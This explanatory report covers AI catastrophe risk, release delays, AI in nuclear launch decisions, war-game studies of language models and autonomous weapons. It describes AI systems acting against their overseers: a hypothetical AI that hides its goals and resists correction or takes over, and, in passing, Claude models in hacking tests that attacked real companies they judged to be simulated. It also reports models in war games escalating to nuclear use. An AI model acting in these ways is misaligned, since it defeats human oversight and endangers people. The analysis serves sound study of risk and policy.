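Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. But if an AI could overpower humanity and had goals that its makers never intended, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it. Any test before that point involves a system that is too weak to overpower humanity or has not yet had the chance, so good behaviour in the test does not show what the system will do once it can win. Safety methods would therefore have to work the first time in conditions that nobody has tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare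 the task to launching a space probe, because engineers cannot bring the probe back for repairs.

If they are right, releasing a model in small stages offers little protection, because one escaped copy could do the damage even if only 200 organisations have access. The danger could also come before the first public stage, while the company is using the model to build its successor. The 14-day wait at least addresses that period, which an ordinary staged release does not.

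One reply is that weaker systems will show warning signs first. The testing incidents of 2026 revealed reckless behaviour in models that people could still switch off, and the developers improved their monitoring as a result. This is evidence that developers can learn from failures before they become fatal. But OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks without understanding them, and a fix that works for today's models may not work for one that hides its intentions. The reply is right only if the warnings come early, somebody understands them, and the lessons still apply to much stronger systems.

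Abilities may also grow gradually across many companies, so that no single system can overpower everyone else. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That would make a first failure survivable if the defending systems are themselves trustworthy. They may not be if every company trains its models in similar ways and overlooks the same fault.

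One can also accept the argument and conclude that developers should not build such a system yet, which is roughly the view of Lifland's group. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate an international slowdown, and wait until developers know with high confidence how to build very dangerous systems safely, which it expects to take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. They disagree mainly about how hard the problem is, and releasing today's models in stages cannot settle that.

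### What delay costs

OpenAI complained that the government's restrictions on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. The harm from such a delay is easy to overstate, because customers still have the previous model and miss out only on the improvement.

Suppose the improvement is worth B per day and a delay lasts D days. If the delay has a probability q of preventing a loss L, it is worth the cost when

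q × L > D × B.

For a fault that would cancel out the benefit of 1,000 days of the improvement, a 14-day delay is worthwhile only if q exceeds 1.4%. If the fault would cancel out only two days' benefit, q would have to exceed 700%, so even a delay that was certain to prevent it would not be worthwhile. This favours releasing quickly when the possible faults are small and reversible, and waiting when they are large or permanent. But a developer seldom knows L for a fault it has not found.

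The formula also leaves out who bears the losses. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a software company in Project Glasswing could use the model to search its own code for flaws, while a small hospital outside the programme could not. The hospital benefited if a partner repaired a program it used, but only after installing the update. Flaws in software the hospital had written itself remained unfixed.

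Delay could do much more harm if AI speeds up medicine, the prospect that drew Amodei, a former biologist, to the field. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI eventually prevented 1% of those deaths, postponing it by a month would lead to about 50,000 more deaths, because treatments would arrive too late for those patients.

But human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a month's delay that led to 50,000 deaths would, on average, save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about six in a million. Whether a delay would achieve even that depends on what developers do with the month, and a reduction that small is impossible to measure.

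## Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

A government cannot test AI on nuclear launch decisions the way developers can give a model to 200 organisations before releasing it to everyone, because there is no small or harmless version of the decision to learn from. Many people who accept AI in cars and offices therefore want to keep it out of this decision. They oppose autonomous control, in which a system's decision takes effect without a person approving it.

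### Why nobody could test an automatic launch system

A mistaken launch can't be undone, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and the country it hits would probably fire back. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw a chatbot that flattered users, but an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about 30 minutes. A government that wants to respond before the missile lands has even less time to discover an error.

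Realistic tests barely exist. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that in 1979 and 1980, American command centres conferred about a possible missile launch 1,500 to 2,000 times a year. They judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be potential threats to North America. Suppose an AI had to decide whether to launch in response to 100 such alarms a year, and a real attack came once in 1,000 years. Only one alarm in 100,000 would be real. An AI that recognised 99.9% of false alarms would still mistake one in 1,000 for an attack, and so launch by mistake about once a decade.

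To reduce this to one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, the AI would have to misjudge no more than one false alarm in a million. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this standard would take three million false alarms without an error, or 30,000 years' worth.

Replaying old sensor recordings, much as OpenAI replays old conversations, could save engineers time, but it wouldn't show whether the AI can recognise a real attack. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so the right response to every recorded alarm is to do nothing, and a program that could never launch anything would get a perfect score. To test the AI on an attack, engineers would have to invent one, and a real enemy might do something else.

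Two opposing systems could also react to each other. Suppose an American system mistakes a reflection for a missile and sends bomber crews to their aircraft. A Russian system detects the preparations and readies missiles, which the American system then counts as further evidence of an attack. Neither country could find this loop by testing only its own system. If both systems had learned from similar data, they might also misread the same event at once, a correlated failure like that of Waymo's stalled cars.

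But people have the same few minutes, and no more experience of nuclear attack than a machine has. The argument for excluding AI therefore also depends on how well people judge such alarms.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, had to decide whether the warning was genuine. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened.

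The Soviet Union had just added satellites to its ground radars, which could extend the warning of an attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. The satellites looked for the infrared glow of missile exhaust. Sunlight can resemble this glow, so the designers had the satellites view American missile fields at a grazing angle, where the atmosphere absorbs more of the background light. But that night the satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana lined up, and at that angle high clouds above the base probably reflected far more sunlight into the sensors than usual. The system reported one launch, and then four more.

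Petrov believed that the United States would begin a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so he treated the alarm of five missiles as false. The Soviet Union later added a satellite to view the missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

The case shows that a warning system can fail through a coincidence its designers did not expect, even when they have taken precautions against that kind of error. It also shows that a person can catch the error by using knowledge the computer lacks, such as how wars start, but we can't infer from one case how often people would do so. Even if only 5% of officers would have judged the alarm correctly, there was a 5% chance that one of them would be on duty. The historical record is also biased, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left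 to study it.

Petrov also may not have prevented a war. Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and several levels of command above Petrov would have reviewed the alarm. Forden and colleagues find it unclear who could have ordered a launch. Petrov could not know what his superiors would do, and he came to believe that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat. Human review is a weaker safeguard than his story suggests if officers expect to be punished for overruling a computer.

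### A person in the loop in June 1980

American officers had handled a false alarm less well three years earlier. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers, showed two incoming missiles, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD, which received data from all the warning satellites and radars, reported that no sensor had detected an attack.

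The false numbers kept coming back, and one display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. At 2:49 officers called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off. They ended the alert after 33 minutes, slightly longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive. Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again.

A faulty 47-cent computer chip caused the false alarm. It inserted the digit 2 into a message that NORAD sent constantly to check that its circuits worked, so a feature meant to reveal faults had created a new way for the system to fail. Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed the error, because the displays showed hundreds and then thousands of missiles.

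*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes from this that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers could see direct data from some of the sensors showing no attack, but they still gave weight to a display of random numbers. If an AI had produced a detailed assessment instead, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the AI reached its conclusion. In the officers' defence, they took only steps they could reverse, and nobody called the president into a conference.

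A rule that only a person may order a launch therefore leaves a lot of room for AI to influence that person:

| Task | What AI might do | How an error could affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether a signal comes from a missile | The president believes an attack is certain |
| Planning | Draft and rank possible responses | The most cautious response never reaches the president |
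| Communications | Translate, summarise and prioritise messages | An offer to negotiate arrives late or looks like a threat |
| Launch | Give the order | Nobody is left to catch the error |

With the first three errors, a person is still in charge but may have only minutes to read a summary and choose from a short list of options. Automation bias makes them less likely to question the summary or the options. So how AI models would advise a leader matters even if none of them ever has the authority to launch.

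### What simulated crises have found

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran ten simulations of each combination.

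GPT-3.5 launched nuclear attacks in about 0.2% of its actions in the scenario that began peacefully. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this averages 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched any. By the rule of three, however, 30 peaceful simulations without a launch only show that a model would probably use nuclear weapons in fewer than 10% of such simulations. A base version of GPT-4, without the training that makes a model a safe assistant, chose a nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

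Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They did not have to do what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation:

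| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2's choices look more extreme than they were. Payne included a rule that sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions on those turns. Gemini started the third all-out war deliberately.

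Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different scenarios. Still, a real nuclear crisis would have a deadline, so testing a model only without one could miss dangerous behavior.

The models also had eight ways to make concessions and never used any of them. When one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. In the game between two copies of Claude, nuclear use began on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7, which is some evidence for the fear that two automated systems would push each other to escalate.

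Models looked more restrained in a later study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and wording, and asking each question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

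Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. If each of two players used nuclear weapons on 1.9% of turns, independently, about 46% of 16-turn games would include nuclear use. That is about half of Payne's 95%, so the rest of the difference must come from the models, the scenarios or the rules.

### Whether a war game predicts real conduct

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions gave up territory. A model that fires imaginary missiles to win a game might advise a real president differently. The models could also tell that the countries were fictional, and the hacking incidents showed that believing a situation is not real can make a model more reckless.

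Some of the games' artificial features would, however, be present in real use. Rivera and colleagues expect that military users would also give a model national goals and a history of the conflict. A general who told a model to prevent the loss of a province would be creating a situation similar to Payne's game.

The models' results would be more informative if compared with people's. Payne cites an earlier war game about a crisis between the United States and China, as do Jensen and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than human security experts. But the experts were also playing a game, and nobody can check either group's choices against a real nuclear war.

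The results on consistency depend less on realism. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English. It may be reasonable for advice to differ between countries, but it should not depend on the language. Human leaders may be inconsistent too, but no one can test this by having a president face the same crisis repeatedly.

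These experiments show that small changes in a question can alter a model's advice about nuclear war, which is a good reason not to let that advice take effect automatically. They cannot establish how likely a model is to start a nuclear war.

### The case for an automated response

In the best-known proposal for such a system, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the time to respond to an attack is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. If an attack could kill the president before anyone ordered retaliation, an enemy might hope to escape it, and deterrence would weaken.

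Under one proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. The president would therefore exercise judgement before the crisis rather than during it. This has some appeal, because a president who spends a month choosing among responses may choose better than one who has just woken up and has six minutes to decide.

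But the president would not have decided whether an attack was happening, and the errors of 1980 and 1983 were about that question. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that AI fails in many ways and that nuclear conflict offers "no iterative learning process". They present the system as one option among several, and care more about the shrinking decision time than about this solution. Within a month, O’Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

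Suppose the system would mistakenly launch in one of every million false alarms. At 100 false alarms a year, it would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidental nuclear war each year. If the annual chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000, the system would have to deter more than a tenth of such attacks to reduce the overall risk. It might, but nobody can measure how much risk it would add or remove.

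The Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter. Leaders could activate it if they feared losing control of their forces, and it could launch the remaining missiles very quickly. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said it still works. Such a system can reduce the danger that a false alarm leads to a launch. A leader who is sure the country can retaliate even if its government is destroyed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and can wait to see whether any missiles land.

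This argument does not support Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, however, because their AI would respond to its own assessment of approaching missiles. They also consider making US missiles and command centres so hard to destroy that a president could respond after an attack, which would provide most of Perimeter's benefit without automation. They object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, but firing back sooner would not stop the missiles already on their way.

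The case for using AI is stronger in early warning. AI could compare data from many satellites and radars within seconds, and during the 1983 false alarm it might have noticed that the supposed launches came from where sunlight was reflecting off clouds. Engineers also have plenty of training data, because countries regularly test missiles and launch rockets into space. But that data will contain few of the strange coincidences that cause the worst false alarms, so a system trained on it may be confidently wrong when one occurs.

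Greater accuracy might also make people trust the system too much. In the earlier example, one alarm in 100,000 was real. If AI removed nine tenths of the false alarms, one in 10,000 would be real. An officer should still assume that any alarm is almost certainly false, but may find that harder to remember when alarms are rare and the system has an excellent record.

### What governments have promised

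The clearest international statement dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain under "human control". Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never stated this before. China's official summary contained a similar statement, Dawn reported. The agreement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI for warning and planning.

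American policy goes further in some respects. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise should cover warning systems, since they inform that decision, but having a person simply pass on an AI's assessment might be enough to meet it. A later administration can also replace the review.

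Congress has been slower to turn the policy into binding law. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, but it did not pass. The defence act of December 2024 contains a weaker statement of policy: AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action.

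According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control. They are the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may have made a broader promise in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the talks that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

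Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone, but the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of 2024, since an officer who presses a button whenever a computer prompts it is involved. The 2024 statement is therefore still the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons.

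### How anyone could check

Inspectors can count missiles and visit silos, but software is much easier to hide. A government could show inspectors a launch system that requires two officers with keys, then install a different version after they leave. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret while building it. Letting inspectors examine the real launch system would also show them how to disrupt it, which no nuclear power is likely to accept.

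*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It concludes that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries used such models today. That conclusion is too pessimistic about a simple ban on letting AI make the launch decision. To check compliance with such a ban, inspectors would only need to know whether an AI can send the launch order, and would not have to predict how it would behave in a war.

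Outsiders could get partial evidence of whether a government keeps AI out of the launch decision. The government could publish its launch rules, or install physical switches that only a person can operate and demonstrate them on retired equipment. Intelligence agencies might also learn of a secret system from the people who built it. But none of this would show whether the officers at the switches use their own judgment.

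A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions is partly self-enforcing, because few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without their approval. Unlike a limit on missiles, it is worth keeping even if the other side cheats. Leaders would be most tempted to break it in a crisis, when they fear that an attack will destroy the government before it can respond. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce this fear, so they may do more than inspections to keep people in control.

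Governments can also prepare for accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Payne's simulation, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and its opponent saw an ordinary attack. A government that had such an accident could use the channel to tell the other side. It couldn't prove that it was telling the truth, but the message would give the other side a reason to wait.

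## Weapons that select targets without a person

Several nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have promised to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches. Governments have no such agreement about conventional weapons, some of which have selected their own targets for decades. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The person who activated it may therefore not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

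The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) distinguishes three levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects each target or group of targets | The weapon does not attack | A drone that flies into a vehicle its pilot has marked |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | An air-defence system in automatic mode |
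| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon | The attack goes ahead | A munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar |

If the operator hesitates, a weapon at the first level does not attack, while one at the second level goes ahead. The levels describe only what operators are allowed to do, and operators may lack the time or information to do it well, as American crews found in 2003.

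### How Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Its computer classifies each object largely by how it moves. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado also failed to answer an electronic query about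 whether it was friendly, probably because its equipment had broken down.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not check their display against data from other radars. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

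On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). The system was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, so it could not fire. A commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready as a precaution, and the system fired as soon as they did, without anyone having given an order to shoot.

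Both errors began when a computer misclassified the target, though a person approved only the first launch. The operators got almost all their information about the target from that computer, so asking them to confirm the classification added little protection.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. The system had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the first 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile, so even a very low misclassification rate was likely to kill friendly pilots. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed some 60,000 flights without an error to show in advance that the rate was lower than that. A smaller test might have been enough, because many of the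 flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the rate per encounter was higher.

Exercises and tests had already revealed these faults, but the Army had gone on teaching people to trust the system. The board noted that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also revealed the misclassification problem, but that the Army had not prepared its crews for it.

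The board recommended giving operators more control over what Patriot does. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then noticing its one mistake within seconds. A veto helps little unless the operator knows how the system tends to fail, has practised overruling it, and has another source of information.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

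Patriot's operators at least had decades of experience with a system that did one job. In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over whether much newer and more general AI models should control weapons, and who should decide.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all restrictions and allow every lawful use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

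In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the safeguards they would need do not exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. In an earlier email, Amodei had told officials that Anthropic's restrictions came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

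The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a lawful tool. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 27 February he wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for lawful purposes, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the restrictions. Having to call would be a serious problem for an officer with a minute to act. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

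These positions conflict less than the quarrel suggests. A manufacturer can refuse to supply an engine for a kind of aircraft in which it expects the engine to fail, without claiming the right to fly the aircraft, and the air force can buy another engine. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and that he could choose from many other suppliers. Saying that a use is lawful is also a weak answer to a worry about reliability, because the laws of war forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians but set no numerical limit on a weapon's mistakes.

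The disputed use may not have existed. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the department was using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The restrictions were also purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department did with Claude.

Hegseth went beyond changing suppliers by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security under two laws, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the measures would have reduced the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

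The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but confirmed that the department may choose any supplier it likes. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the second law is broader, and the majority read it to cover even a supplier that shapes its product's behaviour for good reasons. The judges worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the law for companies that enforce their restrictions honestly and openly. In October Anthropic asked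 the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon, although its unpredictability did come up. At a hearing in May, one of the judges who later sided with the department called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the department conceded in the other case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The judge's concern therefore applies just as much to competitors' models, and is a fairly good reason to keep all of them out of weapons until somebody has tested them much more thoroughly.

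Later events gave Anthropic's claim some support. In the hacking tests described above, Claude models attacked real companies, in some cases because they had wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated. A weapon that reasoned this way might dismiss signs that the people in front of it were real civilians. This evidence is indirect because it comes from hacking exercises rather than combat.

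### What better tests could settle

Amodei's objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough, and Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons also depends on performance. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He reasons that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until someone has fired at it, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot at a shadow. It also wouldn't act out of anger or revenge. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. He proposes an "ethical governor", a program that checks every planned attack against the laws of war and blocks those that break them.

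One of Arkin's examples is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress misread it and reported that the airliner was descending towards them. In the Patriot case, by contrast, people trusted a computer that was wrong. These two cases don't show which kind of error is more common.

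Arkin's claim is about results, so tests could support or refute it. Suppose soldiers at checkpoints wrongly shoot at civilians in one of every 500 tense encounters. By the rule of three, a robot would have to get through 1,500 such encounters without a mistake to show that it is no worse. An army could stage that many with actors. But a real enemy would study the robot and learn to look like whatever it spares, so a good record against actors might not last a week in a war. Some legal judgements are also hard to test. A commander has to weigh the civilian deaths an attack may cause against its military value, and where experienced lawyers disagree, testers have no agreed answer to compare with the robot's. Arkin accepts that such robots are not ready, and he supports a moratorium until they can meet the standard, but not a permanent ban.

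In 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require commanders to judge an attack in its circumstances and to call it off if it turns out to be unlawful, which is difficult if they don't know what the weapon will hit. The ICRC's argument also concerns the weapon's surroundings. Better tests can make a weapon's response to a school bus more predictable, but they cannot predict whether a school bus will drive into the area three hours after somebody activates the weapon. For autonomous weapons that stay legal, the ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and in what situations the weapons operate, as well as a person who can intervene in time.

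### Speed and jammed communications

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because people are sometimes too slow. A missile flying at 700 metres a second reaches a ship about 36 seconds after it appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away. If an officer needs ten seconds to assess each missile, there is time to deal with only three, and a fourth will hit the ship. Tests can show whether an automatic defence does better than the officer would. Its task is easier than that of Arkin's robot, because few civilian objects fly towards a warship that fast.

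The other military argument is that communications can be jammed. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose their video link to jamming just before the drone reaches its target, so some drones can now steer themselves for the last stretch towards a target the pilot has already marked. A person still chooses the target in these cases. The harder question is whether a drone that loses its link should look for a new target by itself. Its owner can avoid this by programming it to turn back or crash somewhere harmless, or by controlling it through a long fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. Those options reduce range or waste drones, and an army that is losing may not accept these drawbacks, particularly if the other side's drones are already looking for targets by themselves.

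The ICRC's proposals would rule out autonomous weapons that target human beings, where the moral objections are most convincing. They would leave room for most missile defences, where the need for speed is most convincing. These defences fire at objects for short periods around a fixed place or a ship.

### What tests cannot settle

The proposed ban on targeting people and the argument from dignity would both apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The argument from dignity holds that a machine wrongs the people it kills because it cannot understand what it is taking from them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, presented it to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

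The Catholic Church has taken a similar position. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, cites the Holy See's renewed call in February for a moratorium on developing AI weapons. The word "oversight" is loose enough that an officer who supervises a hundred drones with a veto over each could claim to exercise it.

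One reply to the dignity argument is that artillery shells don't understand their victims either. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody aimed the shell and has to live with the decision. A more difficult reply is that machines might kill fewer civilians. Suppose that soldiers in some war would wrongly kill 100 civilians and machines would kill 60. Someone who still insists on soldiers has to believe that avoiding death by machine is worth 40 more deaths, and most of those 40 people would presumably disagree. Defenders can say that machines will not do better, but then they are arguing about reliability instead of dignity. Still, the numbers may not settle the question. Many people would refuse to let a machine decide criminal cases even if it convicted fewer innocent people, because they think the accused are owed a human judge.

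If an autonomous weapon kills a family, it may be impossible to convict anybody of a crime, because the commander may not have intended the deaths and the programmers may not have foreseen them. Better tests would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is responsible when they happen. A government could solve part of the problem by law, for example by holding the commander who activates a weapon liable for what it does, though commanders might then refuse to use it.

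The Defense Department's claim against Anthropic does not depend on reliability either. If an elected government should decide how its army fights, that is true whether Claude makes a mistake in one attack in ten or one in a million.

### The American directive

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

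The directive is stricter about testing. Developers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get new instructions. Operators need displays they can easily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Developers have to retest the weapon after changes, including those from machine learning. These rules address several of the faults that killed the three airmen in 2003, but the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of tests.

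The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massive attacks, which is roughly what Patriot was doing in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need.

The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it. Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days and to report annually on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. But Hegseth's January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that may waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On its face, that power could extend to the directive's tests. The board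 could not waive them if Congress wrote them into law.

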